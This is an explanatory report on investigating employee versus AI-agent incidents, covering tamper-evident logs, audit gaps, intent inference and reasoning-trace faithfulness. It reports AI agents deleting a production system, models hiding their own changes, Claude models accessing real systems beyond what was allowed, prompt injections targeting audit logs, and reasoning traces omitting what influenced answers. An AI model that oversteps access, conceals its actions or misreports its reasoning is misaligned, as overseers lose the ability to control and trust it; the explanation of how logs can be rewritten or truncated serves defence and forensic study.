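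For the most part, Amazon's critics ask who chose to delete the system, while Amazon asks who made the deletion possible. Both explanations could be right, since an agent can make a bad choice with access it should never have had. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, fits its explanation but would also limit the damage from an agent's poor judgement, so it does not help to decide between them. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that management had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use for the tool, which makes it harder to blame the error entirely on individual engineers.

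Outsiders cannot tell from the published evidence which explanation is right. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer its own explanation. Amazon's statement includes none of the records that would help most: the engineers' request, Kiro's permissions at the time, any approval and the session transcript. Because Amazon both built and used the agent, it would have to answer to its customers under either explanation. If another company had been using Kiro, the choice between "user error" and "AI error" could have decided whether that company or Amazon bore the loss.

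## Checking that the record is complete and unaltered

If Amazon published its records on Kiro, outsiders would still have to decide whether to trust them. An investigator inside a company has the same problem. Suppose the mail server shows that Keller's agent emailed the customer list to Moreau at 14:02, and the agent's own log shows no such email. The explanation determines what the investigator should look for next:

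| What went wrong | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the event | The agent sent the email through a script that the logging software did not cover | Another system's record of the same event |
| The record is gone | A retention setting removed it, or someone deleted it | A gap in the numbering, a count of entries kept elsewhere, or a backup |
| The record is different | Someone replaced Moreau's address with a colleague's | A hash or signature that no longer matches, or an earlier copy |

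Cryptography is very good at exposing changes and fairly good at exposing deletions. It does almost nothing about events that nobody recorded.

### Hash chains

The investigator of the employee's laptop used hashes to show that two files had the same contents. A log can use them to connect each entry to everything before it. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

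where h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash depends on its own entry and on the previous hash, and so on every earlier entry. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a forger can't change an entry and keep its hash.

In the three-entry log below, someone has changed the recipient in the second entry from `j.moreau@outside-firm.example` to `j.moreau@company.example`. The hashes are invented and shortened from 64 characters to four.

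| i | Entry | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01:58, read `contacts.md` | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02:11, send email (recipient changed) | 4ba9 | 91d3 |
| 3 | 14:02:16, reply to Keller | e052 | 2f68 |

An examiner who recomputes the chain finds that the first hash matches but the second does not, so the problem starts at entry 2. The third entry is unchanged, but its hash doesn't match either, because it depends on the second hash.

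A careful forger would also replace the stored hashes with 91d3 and 2f68. The log would then pass the check, and only someone who had kept the old final hash, e052, could tell that it had changed. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, acknowledges that only a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere can reveal that a privileged user has rewritten the whole log. The system therefore lets operators export that hash to storage that nobody can overwrite.

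Someone can also delete entries from the end of the chain without breaking it. If they remove entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed design for agents that work across organisations, reports a short test of its log. The log detected changes to an entry's time, tool or arguments but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

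### Signatures and Merkle trees

A digital signature makes it harder to rewrite the chain. The signer produces it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the recorder signs each entry, a forger without the private key can recompute the hashes but cannot sign the new version.

Nian and colleagues rate a log's protection from 0 to 3: none, append-only, hash-chained, and signed. Their scale leaves out who controls the signing key, which matters just as much. An administrator who can both edit the log and use the key can produce a forgery with valid signatures. Hood's (2026) proposal for agent logs therefore gives the key to the log's operator rather than the agent. Nian and colleagues also point out that signing an old log protects it from then on but cannot show that nobody changed it earlier.

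Hash chains are awkward when an outsider needs to check a single entry. To show that the email to Moreau belongs to a chain of a million entries, the company might have to hand over nearly all the later ones, which may contain other customers' data. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates the method with four records, which would work like this:

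```
a = H(record 1)    b = H(record 2)
c = H(record 3)    d = H(record 4)

ab = H(a, b)       cd = H(c, d)
root = H(ab, cd)
```

Suppose an auditor already holds the root and wants to check record 3. The company supplies the record and two hashes, d and ab. The auditor hashes the record to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the root. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. A log of a million records needs log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

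In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) applied such trees to logs whose keeper may be dishonest. Auditors challenge the keeper to prove that a given entry is still present and that the current log is consistent with the version they saw before. The paper's history tree makes both proofs short. In benchmarks it handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits per second. It protects only events recorded before the keeper became dishonest, and only if auditors issue the challenges.

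### What a valid chain leaves open

None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If a faulty runtime logs "sent" for an email that the mail server rejected, the chain will preserve the mistake. An intruder who controls the computer can also add false entries with valid hashes, and can sign them if the signing key is on the same computer.

A valid hash chain also doesn't show that the log is complete. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), a news article about an open-source logging package of that name, gives the example of a vendor who deletes a day of embarrassing records and recomputes the rest of the chain. The proposed remedy is a witness, an outside party that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. This can reveal that records were deleted after the witness counted them, but not that an email was never logged.

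The investigator can find an email that is missing from the log only by comparing the log with a source that the same fault or person did not affect. For an agent, this could be the mail server's log or the operating system's record of network connections. Gruber and Hilgert also recommend comparing OpenClaw's runtime log with its session transcript. A tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone edited the transcript. For an employee, the investigator similarly compares the laptop with the servers. In both cases, the comparison covers only actions that left a trace somewhere else.

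### Aegis and Agent Flight Recorder

Aegis, the checkpoint for tool calls described earlier, combines a hash chain with signatures. As Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) describe in *AEGIS*, it modifies the software libraries an agent uses to call its model. When the model requests a tool call, Aegis pauses the agent, extracts all text from the arguments, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks and with the company's own rules. It then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for up to five minutes while a person decides. It signs the record with a key specific to that agent and links it to the previous record.

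The median delay of 8.3 milliseconds comes from 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a collection its developers assembled, and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. However, Yuan and colleagues did not report testing whether the log exposes tampering, which is the property an investigator needs most. Aegis also cannot detect calls made outside the libraries it modifies, so it would record the command `bash tidy_up.sh` but not what the script then did.

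Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, did test for tampering. Their recorder stores eight kinds of information about each action:

- the tool call the model proposed
- the policy checks and their results
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had used, with their hashes
- the versions of the agent's code and tools
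- the agent or person that delegated the task

The recorder is designed to leave out the model's reasoning text, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. It would therefore preserve very good evidence of what happened to the customer file but little direct evidence of why.

The recorder chains the entries and combines every hundred or so into a Merkle tree. It then hashes the tree's root together with the result for the previous batch and publishes the final hash on a public blockchain. The entries themselves stay private. To test this, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions, including the last two. The share of attacks detected depended on how many of the methods they had switched on:

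| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | All of these and a public anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions of the log for different readers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed one position in ten because each entry stored the hash of the entry before it, so no entry stored the hash of the last one. Two versions of a log can each be internally consistent, so a reader needs an outside reference to discover that the other exists. The perfect scores hold only if the evidence used for checking survives. If an intruder takes over the computer and cuts off the end of the log, a reader needs a copy from elsewhere to notice.

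Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, so the system adds about 27 microseconds, not the roughly 48 given in the abstract. Either figure is tiny compared with a model's response time. Publishing the hashes would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap blockchain. Because the recorder publishes hashes once per batch, an intruder could still rewrite the most recent events, whose hashes are not yet published. At one event per second and a hundred events per batch, up to 100 seconds of events are exposed.

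The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the right field returned only the relevant one. This advantage comes partly from comparing the structured log with a plain text log, and the researchers wrote both the incidents and the searches. The workloads were artificial, apart from 38 events from real programming sessions that were used only to measure overhead.

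A company investigating its own agent probably needs only a hash chain on write-once storage, which Bindschaedler and colleagues concede is enough for internal audits. Anchoring the record to a public blockchain is more useful when two organisations blame each other and did not agree beforehand on a neutral party to hold the evidence.

### The draft standard for agent audit trails

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for these logs. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The first version, from March, was an individual submission, and no IETF area director had taken charge of it. A revised version of 19 August expires on 19 February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it. There are at least two competing drafts: Hood's, which was due to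 expire on 27 November, and another at the IETF meant to link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution across systems.

Sharif requires a hash chain and makes signatures optional. Each session should end with a closing record that contains a hash of the whole session and, ideally, the number of records, so an examiner can tell if the end is missing. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the log must contain an entry made before any action that changes something outside the agent, and another made afterwards. An investigator who found an authorisation with no matching outcome would know that an entry is missing or that the agent stopped midway.

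Under the draft, an agent may write its own log at the two lowest of five trust levels, but should declare that it does so. At higher levels, a separate component should write the log and sign it with its own key.

The draft's privacy rules would cause an investigator more difficulty. They forbid storing the raw inputs and outputs of actions and replace them with hashes. For the email to Moreau, the record would contain the tool's name, the time and a hash of the arguments, but not the recipient's address. An investigator could use the hash only to confirm exact arguments they already had. A company may keep the full data in a separate system, and would need to do so to support a forensic investigation.

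Privacy law can also require a company to erase an entry, which conflicts with keeping the chain intact. Sharif replaces the entry with a marker that preserves its original hash, so the next link still matches. But someone hiding evidence could presumably create the same marker and cite a privacy request. *aiAuthZ* handles this a little better. It computes the chain from hashes of the content, destroys only the encrypted content, and adds an entry recording the erasure, so an investigator would at least know when it happened.

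### How records go missing

Most missing records probably have ordinary causes. The version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert examined deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, and users cannot change that limit in the settings. It deletes them when the logging component starts up or its configuration changes. An investigator who restarts the agent two days after an incident could therefore destroy the log that would have confirmed the transcript.

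Model providers may hold a copy of the context that OpenClaw does not keep, but usually not for long. As of 2025, OpenAI by default kept what other programs sent to its models through its API, and what the models returned, for up to 30 days. Approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. If a recipient reports a leaked file six weeks after receiving it, the provider's copy may already be gone.

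An intruder may also remove logs, or run the agent where the victim cannot reach its logs. Brian Kuan, the developer of Halo-record, told Zorz that an autonomous agent had carried out about 17,600 actions during an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and that investigators could retrieve only some of its logs. Even with the full set, a person reading one action per minute would have needed twelve days without sleep to finish.

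Audit logs can miss events even in a mature product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for Office documents. In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the audit log would not record that Copilot had accessed the file. Microsoft fixed the fault that month but, according to Korman, decided not to notify customers. An employee who opened the same file directly would normally have left an access record. Customers who relied on logs from before the fix could have wrongly concluded that nobody had read a document.

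Some products have excluded agent activity from their audit logs by design. Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, in January 2026. In early 2026, Anthropic warned business customers on its help pages that their audit logs and data exports did not include Cowork activity. Developers can add or remove such exclusions with any update, so an investigator needs the documentation from the time of the incident.

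Employees' actions go unrecorded more often than AI agents' actions, though usually for simpler reasons. For example, a conversation in a corridor or a message from a personal phone leaves no record on the company's systems.

### Who can alter the record

An ordinary employee can delete files and browser history on a laptop but usually cannot change the mail server's log, while an administrator often can. Muneeb Akhter, who had enough access to delete databases, asked an AI tool how to clear the logs as well. Clearing a log leaves traces. Windows, for example, starts the emptied security log with an entry naming the account that cleared it. The better protection is to send a copy of each entry immediately to a server the administrator does not control. This also works for an agent's log, which an administrator can alter just as easily.

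An agent may have more power over its own record than most employees have over theirs. For example, an OpenClaw agent that can run any command with its user's permissions can presumably edit its own transcripts. It would not need its own motive to do so, because a prompt injection could supply the instruction. Yuan and colleagues' account of Aegis opens with an injected database command that would delete a table called `audit_log`. System cards, the safety reports AI companies publish with new models, have also described rare cases in testing in which a model hid changes it had made.

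A company can prevent most of this by having a separate program write the log where the agent has no write access. Employers already do this with employees, who rarely keep the official log of their own actions.

If an agent's vendor holds the only copy of the log, a customer who asks what the agent did with a file has to rely on the company that might be liable. Signatures do not help much if the vendor also holds the key. Kuan told Zorz that vendors adopt independently checkable logs because it helps them close sales, but he promotes the idea and expects to earn money from a witness service. He also said the current users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. For now, a customer is probably better off demanding its own copy of each record as the agent works.

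### Legal duties to keep records

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people qualify for credit. Three articles divide the work:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
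| 26 | Deployer, the organisation using the system | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |

Other laws can change the six-month minimum. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, and Sharif's August draft still gives August 2026. But in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

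An AI office assistant that emails customer lists would not normally count as high-risk, so these articles would not require the employer using it to log anything. Even where the articles apply, they do not require hash chains or signatures, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note for Article 12, so a provider could comply with a log that an administrator can edit.

Record-keeping rules for human activity are much older and, in some industries, stricter. Under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), broker-dealers must keep their business communications for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. They can keep electronic records in storage that prevents anyone from rewriting or erasing them or, since 2023, in a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, so that an examiner can recreate the original.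 The rule applies to communications about the firm's business, so it presumably covers an AI agent's emails as well as an employee's.

Even this rule works only when messages pass through systems that the firm can record. In December 2021, a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay the SEC $125 million after its employees discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email and the firm did not preserve most of those messages.

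## Establishing why an employee acted

By now the investigator knows that an employee copied the customer list, renamed the copy `agenda.csv` and emailed it to Moreau. The records don't show whether this was an accident, an honest response to someone's request, or theft. The better investigators can establish a person's reasons, the more it matters that an agent's are obscure.

### Inferring intent from conduct

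Intent is what a person meant to do, such as send the list to an outsider, and motive is why they wanted to, such as for money or revenge. Prosecutors generally have to prove intent but not motive, although a motive makes intent easier to believe. A company usually wants to know both.

Courts rarely have direct evidence of a person's intent. New Mexico's standard jury instruction, *General criminal intent* (NMOneSource), lets jurors infer it from all the circumstances, including how the person acted, the means they used and what they said. In *State v. Ferguson*, a Minnesota assault case, witnesses saw Ferguson swing a pool cue at another man's head, but he testified that he had flipped it by reflex because he expected a punch. The trial judge told the jury that circumstantial evidence could prove intent, which "rarely can be established by other means".

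For the customer file, such evidence might look like this (details invented):

| Evidence | Example | Why it is not conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The employee looked up Moreau's firm that morning | The firm may be a possible supplier |
| Concealment | The employee renamed the file and deleted the sent message | Some people name files carelessly and empty their mailboxes every day |
| Messages | The employee had written to Moreau, "I'll send what we discussed" | They may have discussed something else |
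| Motive | Moreau's firm had offered the employee a job | Most people with job offers steal nothing |
| Repeated conduct | The employee had sent Moreau two other lists in October | The mail program may have suggested the same wrong address each time |
| The employee's account | "I meant to send it to Moreau in sales" | A thief could give the same explanation |

The case for theft is stronger when several of these findings support it. Suppose three of them are each four times as likely after a theft as after an accident. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds of theft by 64 (4 × 4 × 4). But if only one misdirected file in 51 is a theft, the odds start at 1 to 50 and rise only to 64 to 50, or about 56 percent. The case is weaker still if two of the findings have the same innocent explanation, such as a habit of tidying up, because they are then not independent. The Akhter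 prosecution had much stronger evidence, including that Muneeb asked about clearing logs within a minute of a deletion.

Courts try to stop juries from inferring too much. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 225. Circumstantial Evidence* (2025) lets jurors infer intent only if every essential fact is proved beyond reasonable doubt and no other reasonable conclusion fits the evidence. Vermont's model instruction used to state that people ordinarily intend the natural and probable consequences of their voluntary acts. According to the *Vermont Model Rules of Criminal Jury Instructions* (2023), the drafting committee cut that sentence for brevity, but the state's supreme court has also criticised it. Anyone who applied the sentence loosely to the customer file would treat the disclosure itself as proof that the employee meant to disclose it.

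Employers usually face a lower standard. When a British tribunal reviews a dismissal for misconduct, for example, it asks whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief, and had carried out a reasonable investigation.

### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often cannot reliably report why they acted, which would leave investigators with more to infer. In one of their studies, 52 passersby chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

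In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and then answered questions, one of which asked them to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the average frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide."

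Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by choosing a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by varying five facts in a woman's job application, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants read the application, rated her on four qualities and reported how each fact had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such facts would influence someone.

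For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the facts' actual effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate. The participants seemed to have no better access to their reasons than people who had only a summary.

These results have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They had mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises their review of earlier research as selective and argues that participants may have responded as they thought the experiment required. The correlations in the job study also compare group averages across only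 five facts, so they are weak evidence of whether any individual knew what had influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know better than observers what they are attending to, feeling and planning. An employee would therefore probably know whether they planned to join Moreau's firm, but may be much less able to say why a caller sounded trustworthy or why they overlooked the address.

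More recent experiments found better self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), participants made repeated choices between homes to rent or films to watch, then reported how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. Reported and estimated weights had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw the same choices were less accurate at judging the weights, even with a bonus for accuracy. Between a third and a half of the participants also correctly identified the method they had used to combine the features, compared with one in six by chance.

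The choices in those studies were simple and low-stakes, and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Carlson (2023) found that people's reports of their own social motives matched the preferences revealed by their choices better than observers' inferences did. But people whose motives deviated from their own standards tended to misreport how much they had wanted to help others, and an employee suspected of theft has a stronger reason to misreport motives than they did.

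Nisbett and Wilson also expected people's explanations to become less accurate with delay, because people forget what was present and fill the gap with a stock explanation. Prompt questioning is not enough by itself, since the shoppers explained their choices immediately and were still wrong. An employee who spent a week planning to take the list probably knows why, but one who clicked on a suggested name in half a second may not. If the investigator asks that employee six weeks later, the answer may be little more than a guess.

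### Defending a choice they did not make

People may even explain choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at fifteen pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

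Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time, and no more than 26 percent by any measure. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some cited features found only in the face they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so the original choice still influenced some explanations.

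Other researchers obtained similar results with different materials. Hall (2010) secretly switched samples that people had tasted or smelled, and the participants detected no more than a third of the switches. *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017) reports an experiment that more closely resembles an investigation. The researchers altered three of each participant's questionnaire answers and then discussed the answers with them. Participants left 39 percent of the alterations uncorrected. An employee may therefore agree with an interviewer who misreads their earlier statement back to them.

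In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked whether people notice such swaps but keep quiet. They ran a computer version with eight swaps in thirty trials and measured the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, with 41 people and colour photographs, participants reported 56 percent of the swaps immediately. When the researchers later revealed the trick, participants correctly picked out 83 percent of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils had also widened during unreported swaps.

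A second experiment, with 23 people and photographs of faces, supported this less clearly. Participants' pupils again widened, but the participants later identified only 29 percent of the swaps they had not reported. Johansson had told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews with the original participants ruled out reluctance to speak up. The methods also differed. The original study used a card trick, which is harder to doubt than a computer, and Grassi and colleagues gave people five seconds to look at the result. The 13 percent figure therefore probably overstates how often people fail to notice, but it is hard to say by how much.

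The newer findings are only partly reassuring for an investigator. In the first experiment, ten people reported no swaps during the task, but eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for choices they had not made. Most of the ten thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. An employee who doesn't know why they sent the file may likewise give a reason because the interviewer seems to expect one.

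### Confessing to something they did not do

Questioning can also change what people say they did. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996), Kassin and Kiechel had students type letters on a computer and warned them not to press the ALT key. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused them of pressing the key. All were innocent and at first denied it. An accomplice of the researchers claimed to have seen some of the students press it. The researchers also varied the typing speed, because fast typists would be less sure of what they had done.

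Of 75 students, 69 percent signed a confession, 28 percent came to believe they had pressed the key, and 9 percent invented details of how it happened. Among those who typed fast and faced a false witness, everyone signed and 65 percent believed they had pressed the key. Among those who typed slowly and faced no witness, 35 percent signed and nobody believed it.

A student could easily press a key by accident, and the only penalty was an unpleasant phone call from a professor. In a review hosted by the interrogation-training company Reid, Welner objects that staged exercises with students do not reproduce the pressures of a serious criminal investigation. Reid has a commercial interest in this argument, but the experiments do have this limitation. *False Confessions* (2025), a survey of the field, covers 130 experiments and only 11 analyses of real cases or interrogations.

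Real cases show that people confess falsely even when much more is at stake. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of Medell Banks, who confessed after days of intense interrogation in Alabama that a baby had been born alive and buried near his property. Doctors later established that the supposed mother had been unable to become pregnant. About 12 percent of more than 3,500 known wrongful convictions in the United States involved a false confession, though this doesn't show how common false confessions are overall.

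Catlin and colleagues combined 29 experiments to compare methods of questioning. Accusatory questioning presumes guilt and may involve exaggerated or invented evidence. In information-gathering interviews, the interviewer builds rapport, asks for a full account and then compares it with the evidence. The odds of a false confession were about 4.4 times as high under accusatory questioning, with no sign that it produced more true confessions. Most participants were American students, so the exact ratio may not apply to offices, but an interviewer who opens with "we know you stole the list" runs a similar risk of getting a false confession.

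### What questioning a person adds

Interviewing the employee can still be useful despite these experiments. People remember events that no computer recorded, such as a remark in a corridor, and can connect them with what they knew and planned at the time. The investigator can ask who wanted the list, when they asked for it and who else heard. Memory fades, however, and an interviewer can distort it, so it is safer to ask for an open account before revealing the records. If the employee denies copying the file, the investigator can then present the evidence from the laptop. A contradiction may still be an honest mistake, since few people remember every file they copied.

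Colleagues can help too, because a person's character and working habits are fairly stable. An accident is easier to believe if the employee has already sent three files to the wrong person this year. But colleagues may be too generous in judging someone they like. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students who saw a teacher behave warmly also rated his appearance and accent more favourably. US federal courts generally bar evidence of a person's character when it is used to show that they acted in keeping with it, though they may admit earlier acts as evidence of intent, planning or the absence of a mistake.

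Witnesses in court testify under oath, and cross-examination makes it harder for them to keep a false story consistent. Under US federal law, perjury carries up to five years in prison. However, employees are not normally under oath in a company's own interviews, and a defendant in a criminal trial can refuse to testify. An oath also doesn't prevent witnesses from being sincerely mistaken about their own reasons.

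The risk of losing a job or reputation discourages lies that the employee expects the investigator to catch, but it also gives a guilty employee a reason to lie. An admission against one's own interest is more credible than an excuse, but the investigator has to consider what the employee would face without it. Someone who would otherwise be accused of theft gives up little by saying "I clicked the wrong name." Even full confessions are hard to judge. In an experiment that Catlin and colleagues describe, police officers were no better than students at telling prisoners' true confessions from false ones, although the officers were more confident.

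Investigators therefore have to test an employee's account against evidence the employee could not have shaped. If the employee says the mail program suggested the wrong Moreau, that person's address should have been among its suggestions, and someone in sales should have been expecting the list. If the employee blames a caller who posed as the finance director, there should be a record of a call shortly before 1:41 p.m., when the employee opened the file. A match rules out many lies and mistakes, though it does not prove the account. If nothing can confirm or contradict the account, the investigator should report the reason as unknown.

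Investigators should hold an agent's explanation to the same standard as an employee's. The agent's obscurity is a disadvantage only to the extent that they can test the employee's account more thoroughly.

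## Establishing why an agent acted

The best evidence for checking an agent's explanation is usually the context, which existed before the agent acted. The investigator may also have a reasoning trace, an explanation the agent wrote afterwards and, rarely, measurements from inside the model.

### The context

A language model produces its output one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness:

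next token ~ P(token | context, output so far; weights)

The weights are numbers the developer set in training, and they are the same for every customer of that model version. The model has no memory outside its context, so unless someone changed the model or its settings, this email must differ from the agent's other emails because of the context or the random choice of tokens.

An investigator who has the exact context the agent had when it emailed Moreau can search it for causes. If it contains two Moreaus and nothing to distinguish them, the agent probably guessed. If it contains a note that "Moreau" means the contact at the outside firm, the note is the likely cause. If it contains hidden instructions to send the list, the investigator should suspect a prompt injection. If it never mentions that Moreau's firm is a competitor, the agent can't have acted on that fact, unless the model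 had learned it in training. Nobody could compile a full record of what an employee knew when they acted, even with complete user activity monitoring.

An investigator can use the context to identify what could have influenced the agent, but not to establish which of those things did. The context may run to hundreds of pages, and an agent can act differently from the same starting point. For example, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The task alone can't explain why those nine runs differed from the other 34. Gruber and Hilgert warn that even a complete reconstruction of an agent's inputs may not yield a single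 explanation.

Context can help explain an agent's actions without fully establishing why it acted. In four earlier incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models' instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Someone who saw only the actions might infer a deliberate attack. The instructions make it plausible that the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

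But Anthropic gave two different explanations. According to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), it wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from this explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents both to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The false instruction was in the context under either explanation, but it was difficult to tell how far the models relied on it and how far they ignored signs that it was wrong.

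### What reasoning traces leave out

A faithful reasoning trace would settle such questions. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether traces are faithful in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their experiment had four steps:

1. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked the question again with a hint that pointed to a different answer. There were six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message that gave the answer and said the sender had obtained it through unauthorised access.
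3. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and corrected the results for switches that would have happened by chance.
4. They checked whether the reasoning acknowledged that the model had used the hint.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. For the hint about unauthorised access, the figures were 41 and 19 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. Training the model to get more answers right made its reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on the other.

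These rates determine how much an investigator can infer when a suspected cause is missing from a trace. Suppose the context contained a hidden instruction, and the investigator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it caused the email. If real influences appear in the trace only 25 percent of the time, and instructions that had no effect never appear, then the instruction's absence lowers the probability only to 43 percent (0.375 ÷ 0.875). If real influences appear 95 percent of the time, its absence lowers the probability to about 5 percent.

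Both models date from early 2025, so their rates should not be applied to current agents. Researchers still use the same basic test, with refinements. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without help, adds hints that suggest a wrong answer, and leaves the questions open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used a mild hint, "I think the answer is [X], but I'm not sure". To collect examples of silent influence, the researchers kept cases in which the hint turned a wrong answer into a right one, and had to discard only three because the reasoning referred to the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the rate also depends on where and how the hint reaches the model. A single figure for "faithfulness" would therefore be of little use in an investigation.

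Researchers planted these hints, and real tasks might not contain anything similar. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, therefore used ordinary questions in reversed pairs. In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat lies south of the river. One answer must be yes, but the model answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, with a sensible argument about hemispheres, and no to the second in 126 of 200. In the example they print of the second answer, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

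They tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, asking each question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model was much more accurate on one version than on the other and its errors matched a general preference for yes or no across similar questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49 percent. The rate was 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it was allowed a small amount of reasoning.

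The 0.04 percent is compatible with Chen and colleagues' 25 percent for the same model because the two figures have different denominators. Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all pairs, including the great majority in which no bias affected the answer, while Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which something had changed the answer. An incident more closely resembles the cases Chen and colleagues counted, because something has already gone wrong.

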